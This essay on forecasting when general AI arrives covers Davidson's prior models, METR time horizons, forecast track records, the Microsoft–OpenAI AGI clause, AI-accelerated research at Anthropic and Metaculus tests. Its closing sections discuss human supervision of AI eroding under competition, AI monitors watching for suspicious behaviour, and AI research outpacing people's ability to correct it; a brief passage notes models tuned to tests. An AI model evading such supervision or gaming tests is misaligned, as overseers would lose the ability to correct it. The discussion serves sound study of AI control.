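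His most general reply is that the choice of model hardly matters. The result depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the outset, how much the forecaster learns from failure, and how fast research is growing. With those fixed, he expects any reasonable alternative to change his estimate by less than a factor of two, though he says his argument for this isn't conclusive. The only exception he could think of was a model in which AGI was especially likely or unlikely between 2020 and 2036.

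Davidson was right that it would have been unreasonable in 1956 to pick out those years. With a measured trend, though, a forecaster can reasonably pick out particular years. Someone using the transistor counts of 1989 could have picked out the years around 2008 and judged 1995 very unlikely. So Davidson's reply works for someone who knows nothing about AI's progress, but stops working once that person has a reliable measure of it.

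A trend can also supply an end point by which success is very likely, but Davidson's model handles end points badly. In his example, a forecaster is sure that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ computing operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the model puts more than half the probability below 10²³, because its tail is so long that 90% fits below 10⁴⁰ only if much of it falls in the first few trials. Davidson recommends that anyone who has an end point spread the probability evenly instead. Spreading the 90% evenly over the 20 tenfold increases would put the halfway point at about 10³¹.

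### Models with several parts

AGI might require success at several separate things, such as vision, planning and social skill. Davidson's conjunctive model treats each part as its own project, with its own first-trial probability, and multiplies the results. If there are two independent parts and each has a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance that both are finished within n years is

(n / (N + n − 1))²

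With N at 100, the two-part conjunctive model gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first century, the same as the simple model with a first-trial probability of 1/300. But its chance of success in the first year is only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 for the simple model. The conjunctive model moves probability from the early years to later ones, and its yearly chance overtakes the simple model's after 25 to 50 years.

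For 2021 to 2036, the simple model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a probability of 4.2%. Davidson's equivalent models give 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred. He also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers must finish each step before starting the next. With ten steps, the yearly chance stays low for longer, then exceeds the simple model's after about 50 years and stays within about a factor of two of it.

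These comparisons hold the chance of AGI in the first century fixed. If someone concludes that AGI is harder because it has many parts, they have to lower that chance separately.

A project with a hundred parts has about the same prospects as a project with one, because the forecaster never learns how many parts remain, only that at least one does. After several decades, quite possibly only one or two are left. The two-part example shows how much this missing information affects the forecast. The table gives the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026, following 70 years without success.

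| What the forecaster knows | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|
| Simple model, no AGI yet | 2.6% |
| Two parts, at least one unfinished | 3.4% |
| Two parts, one finished and one unfinished | 5.6% |
| Two parts, both unfinished | 0.3% |

Switching the model from one part to two changes the estimate by less than a third, but finding out whether one of the two parts is finished changes it by a factor of about 18. A forecaster with a month to spend would therefore do better to study what AI systems can do than to refine the model.

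Davidson gives a starker example in an appendix. Suppose each part had an even chance of success in its first year, and researchers had failed at every remaining part for the 64 years to 2020. If one part remains, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. If three remain, it is 0.8%. That second figure is the same whether there were three parts to begin with or a thousand, because the calculation assumes the parts are independent, so success at 997 of them provides no information about the last three. This is hard to believe, and Davidson calls the independence assumption fairly unrealistic. He left the calculation out of his main estimate because counting the remaining parts would have required him to judge the state of AI.

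The academics who reviewed his report were uneasy about this part of it. One praised the report as the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. He thought it needed more analysis of sequences of breakthroughs, since a forecaster who expects three would have to recalculate after each one. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser complained that a final probability of 7.3% was far more precise than the vague question and inputs allowed. Their complaint doesn't establish whether the figure is too high or too low, but the decimal place is certainly meaningless if information about the remaining steps can change an estimate 18-fold.

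### Measuring AI progress in hours of human work

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can do. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then record how often the model succeeds. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives the method. The chance that a model with horizon h completes a task that takes people a time t is

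1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The slope β measures how quickly a model gets worse as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks it averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

METR found that the 50% horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. If the average slope still applied, the 50% horizon was about 15 hours by then. That would be nine times the figure of a year earlier,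 or a doubling roughly every four months. The conversion is rough, and 15 hours is close to the longest horizon METR's original tasks can measure, since the longest of them took people 16 hours.

The 50% and 80% horizons describe the same models on the same tasks, so a forecaster has to say which one a threshold refers to. With horizons doubling every four months, models will meet a given threshold at 80% about nine months after they meet it at 50%.

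In 2025 METR used nine existing tests to check whether the trend held outside its own tasks.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving, using data on Tesla cars | Not comparable | About 20 months |
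| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful figure | No meaningful figure |

METR didn't find progress clearly slower than exponential in any of these domains. But the horizons differed by up to a hundredfold, and the doubling times by up to tenfold. Part of the gap for computer use may have come from poor tools, since the creators of one test traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

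The measure also fails completely for some tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long, and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Extrapolating from those scores would give a horizon of more than 16 hours of video, but only because long videos aren't much harder than short ones. On a test of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether one of OpenAI's models could do it. Forecasters therefore have to check that the scale tracks difficulty before they extrapolate.

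Another reason for caution is that researchers had to estimate many of the human times without watching anyone do the tasks. It is also easier to train models to do well on tests than on real work, because tests are cheap to run and score. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills barely appear in any of the tests.

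Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from dozens of tests into a single scale, using the kind of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. A forecaster can keep following progress after models have mastered the older tests. But the index has no natural unit. A horizon of 40 hours describes a week's work, while a score on the index has no practical meaning until someone finds out what models with that score can do.

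### Extrapolation still needs a threshold

A measured trend gives a date only when someone specifies the level that counts as success. One forecaster might ask when models will succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 40 hours, and another might ask the same about tasks that take 400 hours. Both start from three hours in April 2026, so the lower threshold requires log₂(40/3), or 3.7, more doublings, and the higher one requires 7.1.

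| Doubling time | 40-hour tasks | 400-hour tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | July 2027 | August 2028 | 13 months |
| 7 months | June 2028 | May 2030 | 23 months |
| 20 months | Mid-2032 | Early 2038 | 5½ years |

Doublings in software have taken four to seven months, so this tenfold disagreement moves the date by one to two years. By comparison, the choice of end date for television moved the duration by 44 years.

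The doubling time is now a bigger source of error than the threshold. Increasing it from 4 to 20 months delays the estimated date of reaching the lower threshold by five years and the higher one by more than nine. The calculation also assumes a constant rate of progress, but the rate may change.

Forecasting AGI this way is harder because nobody knows what time horizon AGI corresponds to. A time horizon covers one kind of task and leaves out cost, which is part of Davidson's definition. People also disagree about what AGI means, which widens the range of possible thresholds. The slowest important skill would set the date. If models are 50 times worse at operating a computer than at writing software, and both abilities double every four months, computer use will reach any given horizon nearly two years after software does. If some necessary skill improves as slowly as Tesla's driving did,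 the delay could be ten years or more. METR similarly argues that automation will depend heavily on the last skills machines acquire.

An imperfect measure of progress can still rule out some timelines. Davidson suggests adjusting his starting estimate according to how large the gap between current systems and AGI is, how fast it is closing, how steady the progress has been, and how sure the forecaster is of these judgments. In 2021 he thought AGI was unlikely in the following few years because the gap was large. The same reasoning can raise an estimate when the gap closes faster than expected.

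### How recent forecasts of AI progress turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. The forecasters included members of the public, AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. In the table below, FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

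| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
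| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, so progress was more than three years ahead of his forecast. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. A forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

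He attributes his mistakes to two problems with how he extrapolated. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster rate continued. He had also misread percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by less than a quarter. Models' scores rise more steadily in odds than in percentage points, so a low score can climb very quickly once it reaches the middle of the scale. On FrontierMath, the odds rose more than twentyfold between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

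A model that scores 94% on the test can gain only six more points, so a forecaster who wants to keep tracking mathematical ability needs harder problems or a combined scale such as Epoch's.

Todd's comparison is good evidence that AI progress beat expectations, but weaker evidence for mechanical extrapolation. Most of the forecasts were judgments that mixed trends with other considerations, and they cover a short period of unusually fast progress. Someone scoring self-driving car forecasts in 2021 would have found them too optimistic, because several companies had promised driverless cars by 2020. The comparison also can't test Davidson's duration model, because his forecast runs to 2036 and concerns AGI.

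Mathematics is a closer test, because it has both a graded measure and binary milestones. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he had thought that coming up with new ideas might be much harder than solving hard problems with known answers. The rising scores were a precursor of the kind Davidson described, and forecasters gave them too little weight.

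Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on total output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Even if scores on a mathematics test rise steadily, a forecaster can't use them to predict when employment will change without a separate estimate of how test scores relate to jobs.

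## Whether general AI will have a datable arrival

AI has overtaken people at many individual tasks, and a few of those achievements have well-known dates. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. If AGI's arrival can be dated in the same way, a forecaster can treat it as a binary milestone and compare it with the atomic bomb. But the chess date is less definite than it looks, and AGI has to cover much more than chess.

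### How long AI took to overtake people at single tasks

Chess programs had been improving for about 40 years before the 1997 match. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack VI won a tournament game against an amateur, and in 1988 Deep Blue's forerunner, Deep Thought, beat a grandmaster. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and won the second by only 3½–2½. Kasparov drew matches with two other programs in 2003. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, the reigning champion, lost 4–2 to a program running on an ordinary PC, and after that few people doubted that computers were better than people at chess. A historian could defend any year from 1997 to 2006 as the date when they became better.

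AI Impacts measured the whole climb, from the level of a human beginner to the top of the human range, and published these results in October 2020:

| Task | Years to cross the human range |
|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 |
| Draughts | Over 30 |
| Go | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | About 20, to high professional level |
| Sorting photographs into categories (ImageNet) | 3 |

Both ends of the range can be hard to date. The first Go program appeared in 1968, but early programs didn't play in rated tournaments. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could therefore say only that programs were better than beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but winning one short match doesn't prove that a program is stronger, so Grace based her end date on a newer version, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. She reasoned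 that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the newer one would have won more than half. Many people remember an earlier date, March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol.

The three years that programs took to cross the human range on ImageNet also depend on which people define that range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level at 81% of pictures right, the median of five people who scored between 74% and 89%. A program first beat that level in 2012. The upper level was one trained person's error rate of 5.1%, which a program beat in 2015. Starting from the best of the five beginners would shorten the crossing to a year or two. Before 2012, researchers had spent at least 14 years getting programs to the beginner level.

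Models have mastered some newer tests even faster. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its mathematics problems. Less than two years later, the best models solved 94%. Very few people could solve most of these problems, so this improvement doesn't count as crossing the human range in AI Impacts' sense.

As with other technologies, the choice of threshold matters less when progress is fast. AI could be said to have become "as good as a person" at chess in almost any year of a half-century, depending on the person, but at ImageNet only in a year from 2012 to 2015. If AI went from the level of an average worker to that of the best experts in three years, across all kinds of work, AGI's arrival could be dated precisely enough for most base rates, even without a natural threshold. That progress will probably take longer than three years, because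 AI won't have general ability until it acquires the skill that takes longest to develop.

### Why AGI may have no arrival date

In a May 2025 essay for AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison between AGI and nuclear weapons, calling it an "anti-analogy". A working bomb was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb affected the war at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property, since they see no level of ability as special and think even a very capable system will change the economy only as fast as people adopt it.

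AGI can be defined by its effects, its inner workings or its test scores, and each kind of definition has a problem. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can show whether it meets this definition. Some researchers define AGI by its inner workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect. Such understanding is hard to observe, and systems can pass tests of behaviour without it. Test scores are easy to check, but developers can build systems that do well on a test and are little use at work.

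After OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while other people saw only a small improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the two groups were thinking of different kinds of work. They also imagine a much better version of o3 that can find any web page and run any program. It would beat everyone at chess by downloading a chess engine, and it might satisfy some definitions of AGI while failing at many ordinary jobs.

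AGI fails the agreement test because informed observers looking at the same system disagree about whether it meets the goal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also expects historians to disagree about when AGI arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about dates is stronger than their argument about effects. They say adoption is slow because firms have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and because governments have to write laws. Few of these delays apply inside a company that builds AI, where the developers are also the first users. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research has other bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing and the need to collect real-world data. But they accept that they could be wrong, that self-improving AI might have some sudden effects, and that early-warning systems for it are worth having. They add that self-improvement could happen long before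 AGI or long after.

### A contract that depended on the date

Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial reason to agree on a date for AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it got commercial rights only to technology developed before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' attempts to define AGI. OpenAI's charter definition was too vague for a contract. According to documents that The Information reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

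A profit figure is easier to check than general ability, but it measures something else. A company could earn $100 billion from systems that are useful but far from general, or build AGI and earn much less.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025). They replaced that agreement six months later.

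| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended, with a non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's April announcement (2026) and Microsoft's matching one don't mention AGI, but they say that payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. The change doesn't prove that nobody could date AGI, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through Microsoft's competitors. But they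 had billions of dollars at stake, and they had tried defining AGI by profit and by expert judgment before settling on a fixed date for the payments.

### How gradual improvement can produce sudden events

A skill that improves gradually can still produce an event with an exact date if the task is all or nothing. A long proof is such a task, because one wrong step invalidates it. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and a system has the same chance of getting each step right, independently of the others.

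| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The system's reliability on a single step rises by less than five percentage points, but its chance of finishing the proof rises from almost nothing to 90%. Real systems can check their work and try again, so the figures are only an illustration, but they show why someone who sees only finished proofs may think an ability appeared suddenly.

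In 2026 AI produced several proofs of this kind. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, after about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, which Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released on 20 November. Someone who counts only the version without a force would therefore choose a date 73 days later.

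These dates are as exact as the date of the first atomic explosion, but each one applies to only a single problem. A forecaster who used one as the arrival date of AGI would have to explain why solving that problem, rather than an easier or harder one, counts as reaching AGI. Deep Blue's victory also had an exact date, and hardly anyone would now choose it as the date of AGI.

### Whether AI research could behave like a chain reaction

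A stronger argument for a natural threshold is that better AI could speed up AI research. Each improvement could then bring the next one sooner, much as neutrons in a chain reaction release more neutrons.

A simple model shows where the boundary would be. Suppose AI ability doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. If f is below 1, the time needed for any number of doublings can never exceed

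6 / (1 − f) months

With f at 0.9, that limit is 60 months. The tenth doubling takes only 2.3 months, and later ones are shorter. With f at 1.1, the tenth doubling takes 14 months and progress keeps slowing down. Shortages of chips, electricity or data would eventually stop the acceleration, so ability wouldn't become infinite after five years. But whether f is below or above 1 still determines whether progress first speeds up or slows down, much as a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depending on whether its neutron multiplication factor is above or below 1.

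The boundary would be much harder to notice in AI than in a reactor. The neutrons in Fermi's 1942 reactor doubled about every two minutes, so the physicists knew within minutes that they had succeeded. In the AI model, four doublings take about 23 months if f is 0.97 and 25 months if f is 1.03, so even after two years of careful measurement, a researcher would still have trouble telling whether the process was speeding up or slowing down.

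The best public evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

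That figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that earlier measurements may have understated Anthropic's models, or that those models may be less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models.

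METR also tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

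Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. But Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which fits a sustained acceleration rather than a single jump.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI ability as the product of two things: the computing power used for training, and how efficiently researchers' methods use it. If computing power grows at a rate c and efficiency at a rate s, ability grows at c + s. To double that growth without adding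 more computing power, efficiency has to grow at a new rate s′, where

s′ = 2(c + s) − c = 2s + c

If computing power and efficiency were growing at the same rate at first, efficiency must now grow three times as fast as before. If efficiency was growing twice as fast as computing power, it must now grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for the uncertainty in METR's figures.

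Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so making them work faster doesn't speed up discovery by the same amount. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in efficiency growth. Doubling or tripling efficiency growth would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

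The assumption that labour and experiments matter equally has a large effect. If efficiency has to grow 2.5 times as fast, equal weights require about six times as much labour. A 70% weight on labour reduces that to less than four times, and a 30% weight raises it to 21 times. People are also poor judges of how much a tool speeds up their work, so the match with the staff's reports is weak support.

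Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of the pace doesn't show that f is below 1. She also argues that AI has to contribute more and more to research just to maintain the faster pace, which is a reason for caution. METR's findings are good evidence that AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic, but only weak evidence that the acceleration will keep growing.

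### Dating Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic defined a threshold for this kind of acceleration before it happened. Under its safety policy, progress must be twice as fast as before, AI's contribution to research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. These conditions are much more precise than any definition of AGI, but people still disagreed about when Anthropic met them.

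| Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 15 July | METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold |
| August | Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than two times |
| 2 November | Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already |
| 10 November | Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected |

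The July assessment comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then. Nobody could distinguish 1.97 from 2 with a confidence interval as wide as METR's later one.

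The November announcement depended on Anthropic's forecasts as well as its data. The policy applies if the company observes or expects a doubling, and Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Including expected doublings helps because measurements of pace lag behind events. If progress doubled in speed on 1 January, the average for the previous 12 months would be only 1.5 times the old rate on 1 July and wouldn't reach double the old rate until the following January. Anthropic has acknowledged that it noticed a significant past acceleration only afterwards.

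An expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic's policy has a separate test, which a model would pass if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to passing.

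The dates in the table span just under four months. A forecaster adding this threshold to a list of technology durations could treat it as a binary milestone, since four months hardly matters in a field that began in 1956, but a regulator deciding whether to inspect a model before release might find that far too long.

### What the same models can't yet do

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the result on that task depends on whether the models are compared with a contractor or an employee.

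Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against Epoch's standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index. Someone who used the index to define AGI and date its arrival would have treated the two models as about equally advanced, despite a large difference in how well they did real work.

Epoch's results are compatible with METR's. A model that makes many mistakes can still speed up a researcher who checks its work and rejects the bad parts, especially on tasks such as programming, where a computer can test the result. An organisation's research could therefore accelerate greatly before it had a model that could replace an employee. The acceleration threshold would then come before AGI in Davidson's sense, which weakens the case for using one as a stand-in for the other. But Epoch tested only its own kind of work, and its standard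 for employees may be higher than most employers'.

The remaining gap may also become harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Metaculus's four tests for "weakly general" AI

Metaculus, a forecasting site, tried to give general AI a clear date by combining several tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to do four things:

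- pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a program by text and try to tell which is which, at the level needed for the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages;
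- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

If a system first passes the four tests at times t₁ to t₄, the earliest possible arrival date is

max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄)

If AI passes three of the tests in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the last in 2031, the arrival date is 2031. Passing the first three ten years earlier wouldn't change that date, but passing the last one in 2027 would make it four years earlier. The forecast is therefore about whichever test takes longest, though it appears to measure general ability.

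People disagree about which test that is. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest, because it is the only one with an opponent. The judges can change their questions when they find a weakness, while an exam stays the same. The test's difficulty also depends on its rules. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Longer conversations with expert judges would be harder.

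A test can disappear before anyone passes it, as happened with the Loebner Prize's silver medal. In 2021, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* had a median forecast of July 2031, from only five forecasters. But the contest had last taken place in 2019, and Metaculus eventually resolved the question as ambiguous. Metaculus' broader question requires only an equivalent test, so somebody has to judge what counts as equivalent.

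The same system also has to pass all four tests. The question's wording, reproduced in Andy Matuschak's notes, requires it to be "unified" enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees while playing a game. A chess engine and a chatbot joined just to pass the tests wouldn't count. This condition can delay the date even after separate systems have passed every test.

Metaculus's users expected weakly general AI on 18 October 2025 when a related market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, opened on another forecasting site. That day passed without anyone announcing a system that met all the conditions. One trader had bet on "no" because the conditions included a video game from 1984 and required a unified system, not because of doubts about reasoning or mathematics. A system could solve a famous open problem in mathematics and still not count as weakly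 general. A company has little commercial reason to train its best model on the game, so the date depends partly on whether anyone chooses to run the test.

### Different dates for different purposes

A date for AGI is useful only if it helps someone make a decision, and different decisions depend on different events. A government that wants to inspect powerful models before release needs a rule that takes effect early, even at the risk of a false alarm. The event that triggers the rule doesn't need to coincide with AGI, or with anything else that historians will later consider important. Anthropic's threshold is a reasonable basis for such a rule because it concerns one specific change and allows for the delay in measurement. A regulator would find it more useful if it had a second condition that outsiders could check, such as a fixed score on a test run by an independent group. The academy's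 definition of fusion ignition worked well because the laboratory couldn't reinterpret it when the results came in.

A technology's economic effects depend on when many people are using it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread, and in Gross and colleagues' sample, the median time from invention to widespread use was 32 years. AI may spread faster, since many users need only an internet connection, but hospitals, courts and factories still have to change how they work. Industries will probably make those changes at different times, so an economist would do better to forecast the year in which AI does a stated share of the work in each industry than to look for one arrival date.

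The date relevant to loss of control is harder to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what a system can do and what people allow it to do, and they argue that companies can keep very capable systems under human supervision. On their view, no level of ability is a point of no return. They expect commercial incentives and regulation to preserve that supervision. Someone who accepts the same distinction but expects competition to erode supervision will reach a different conclusion. A moderately capable system with access to money, computers and other AI systems could be more dangerous than a more capable one that can only answer questions.

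Human control of AI could also weaken gradually. In its filing to investors, Anthropic warned that as AI takes over more of its research, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes". It plans to record critical development work and have AI systems look for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. If such measures failed, the important date would be the last day on which people could have corrected the problem, and they might identify that day only later.

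The chain-reaction comparison is more useful for thinking about whether AI research will stay controllable than for dating AGI. Training runs, experiments and chip manufacturing cause delays that may keep the research controllable, as delayed neutrons do for a reactor. If AI shortens those delays, people will have less time to respond to a warning, whether or not anyone agrees that AGI exists.
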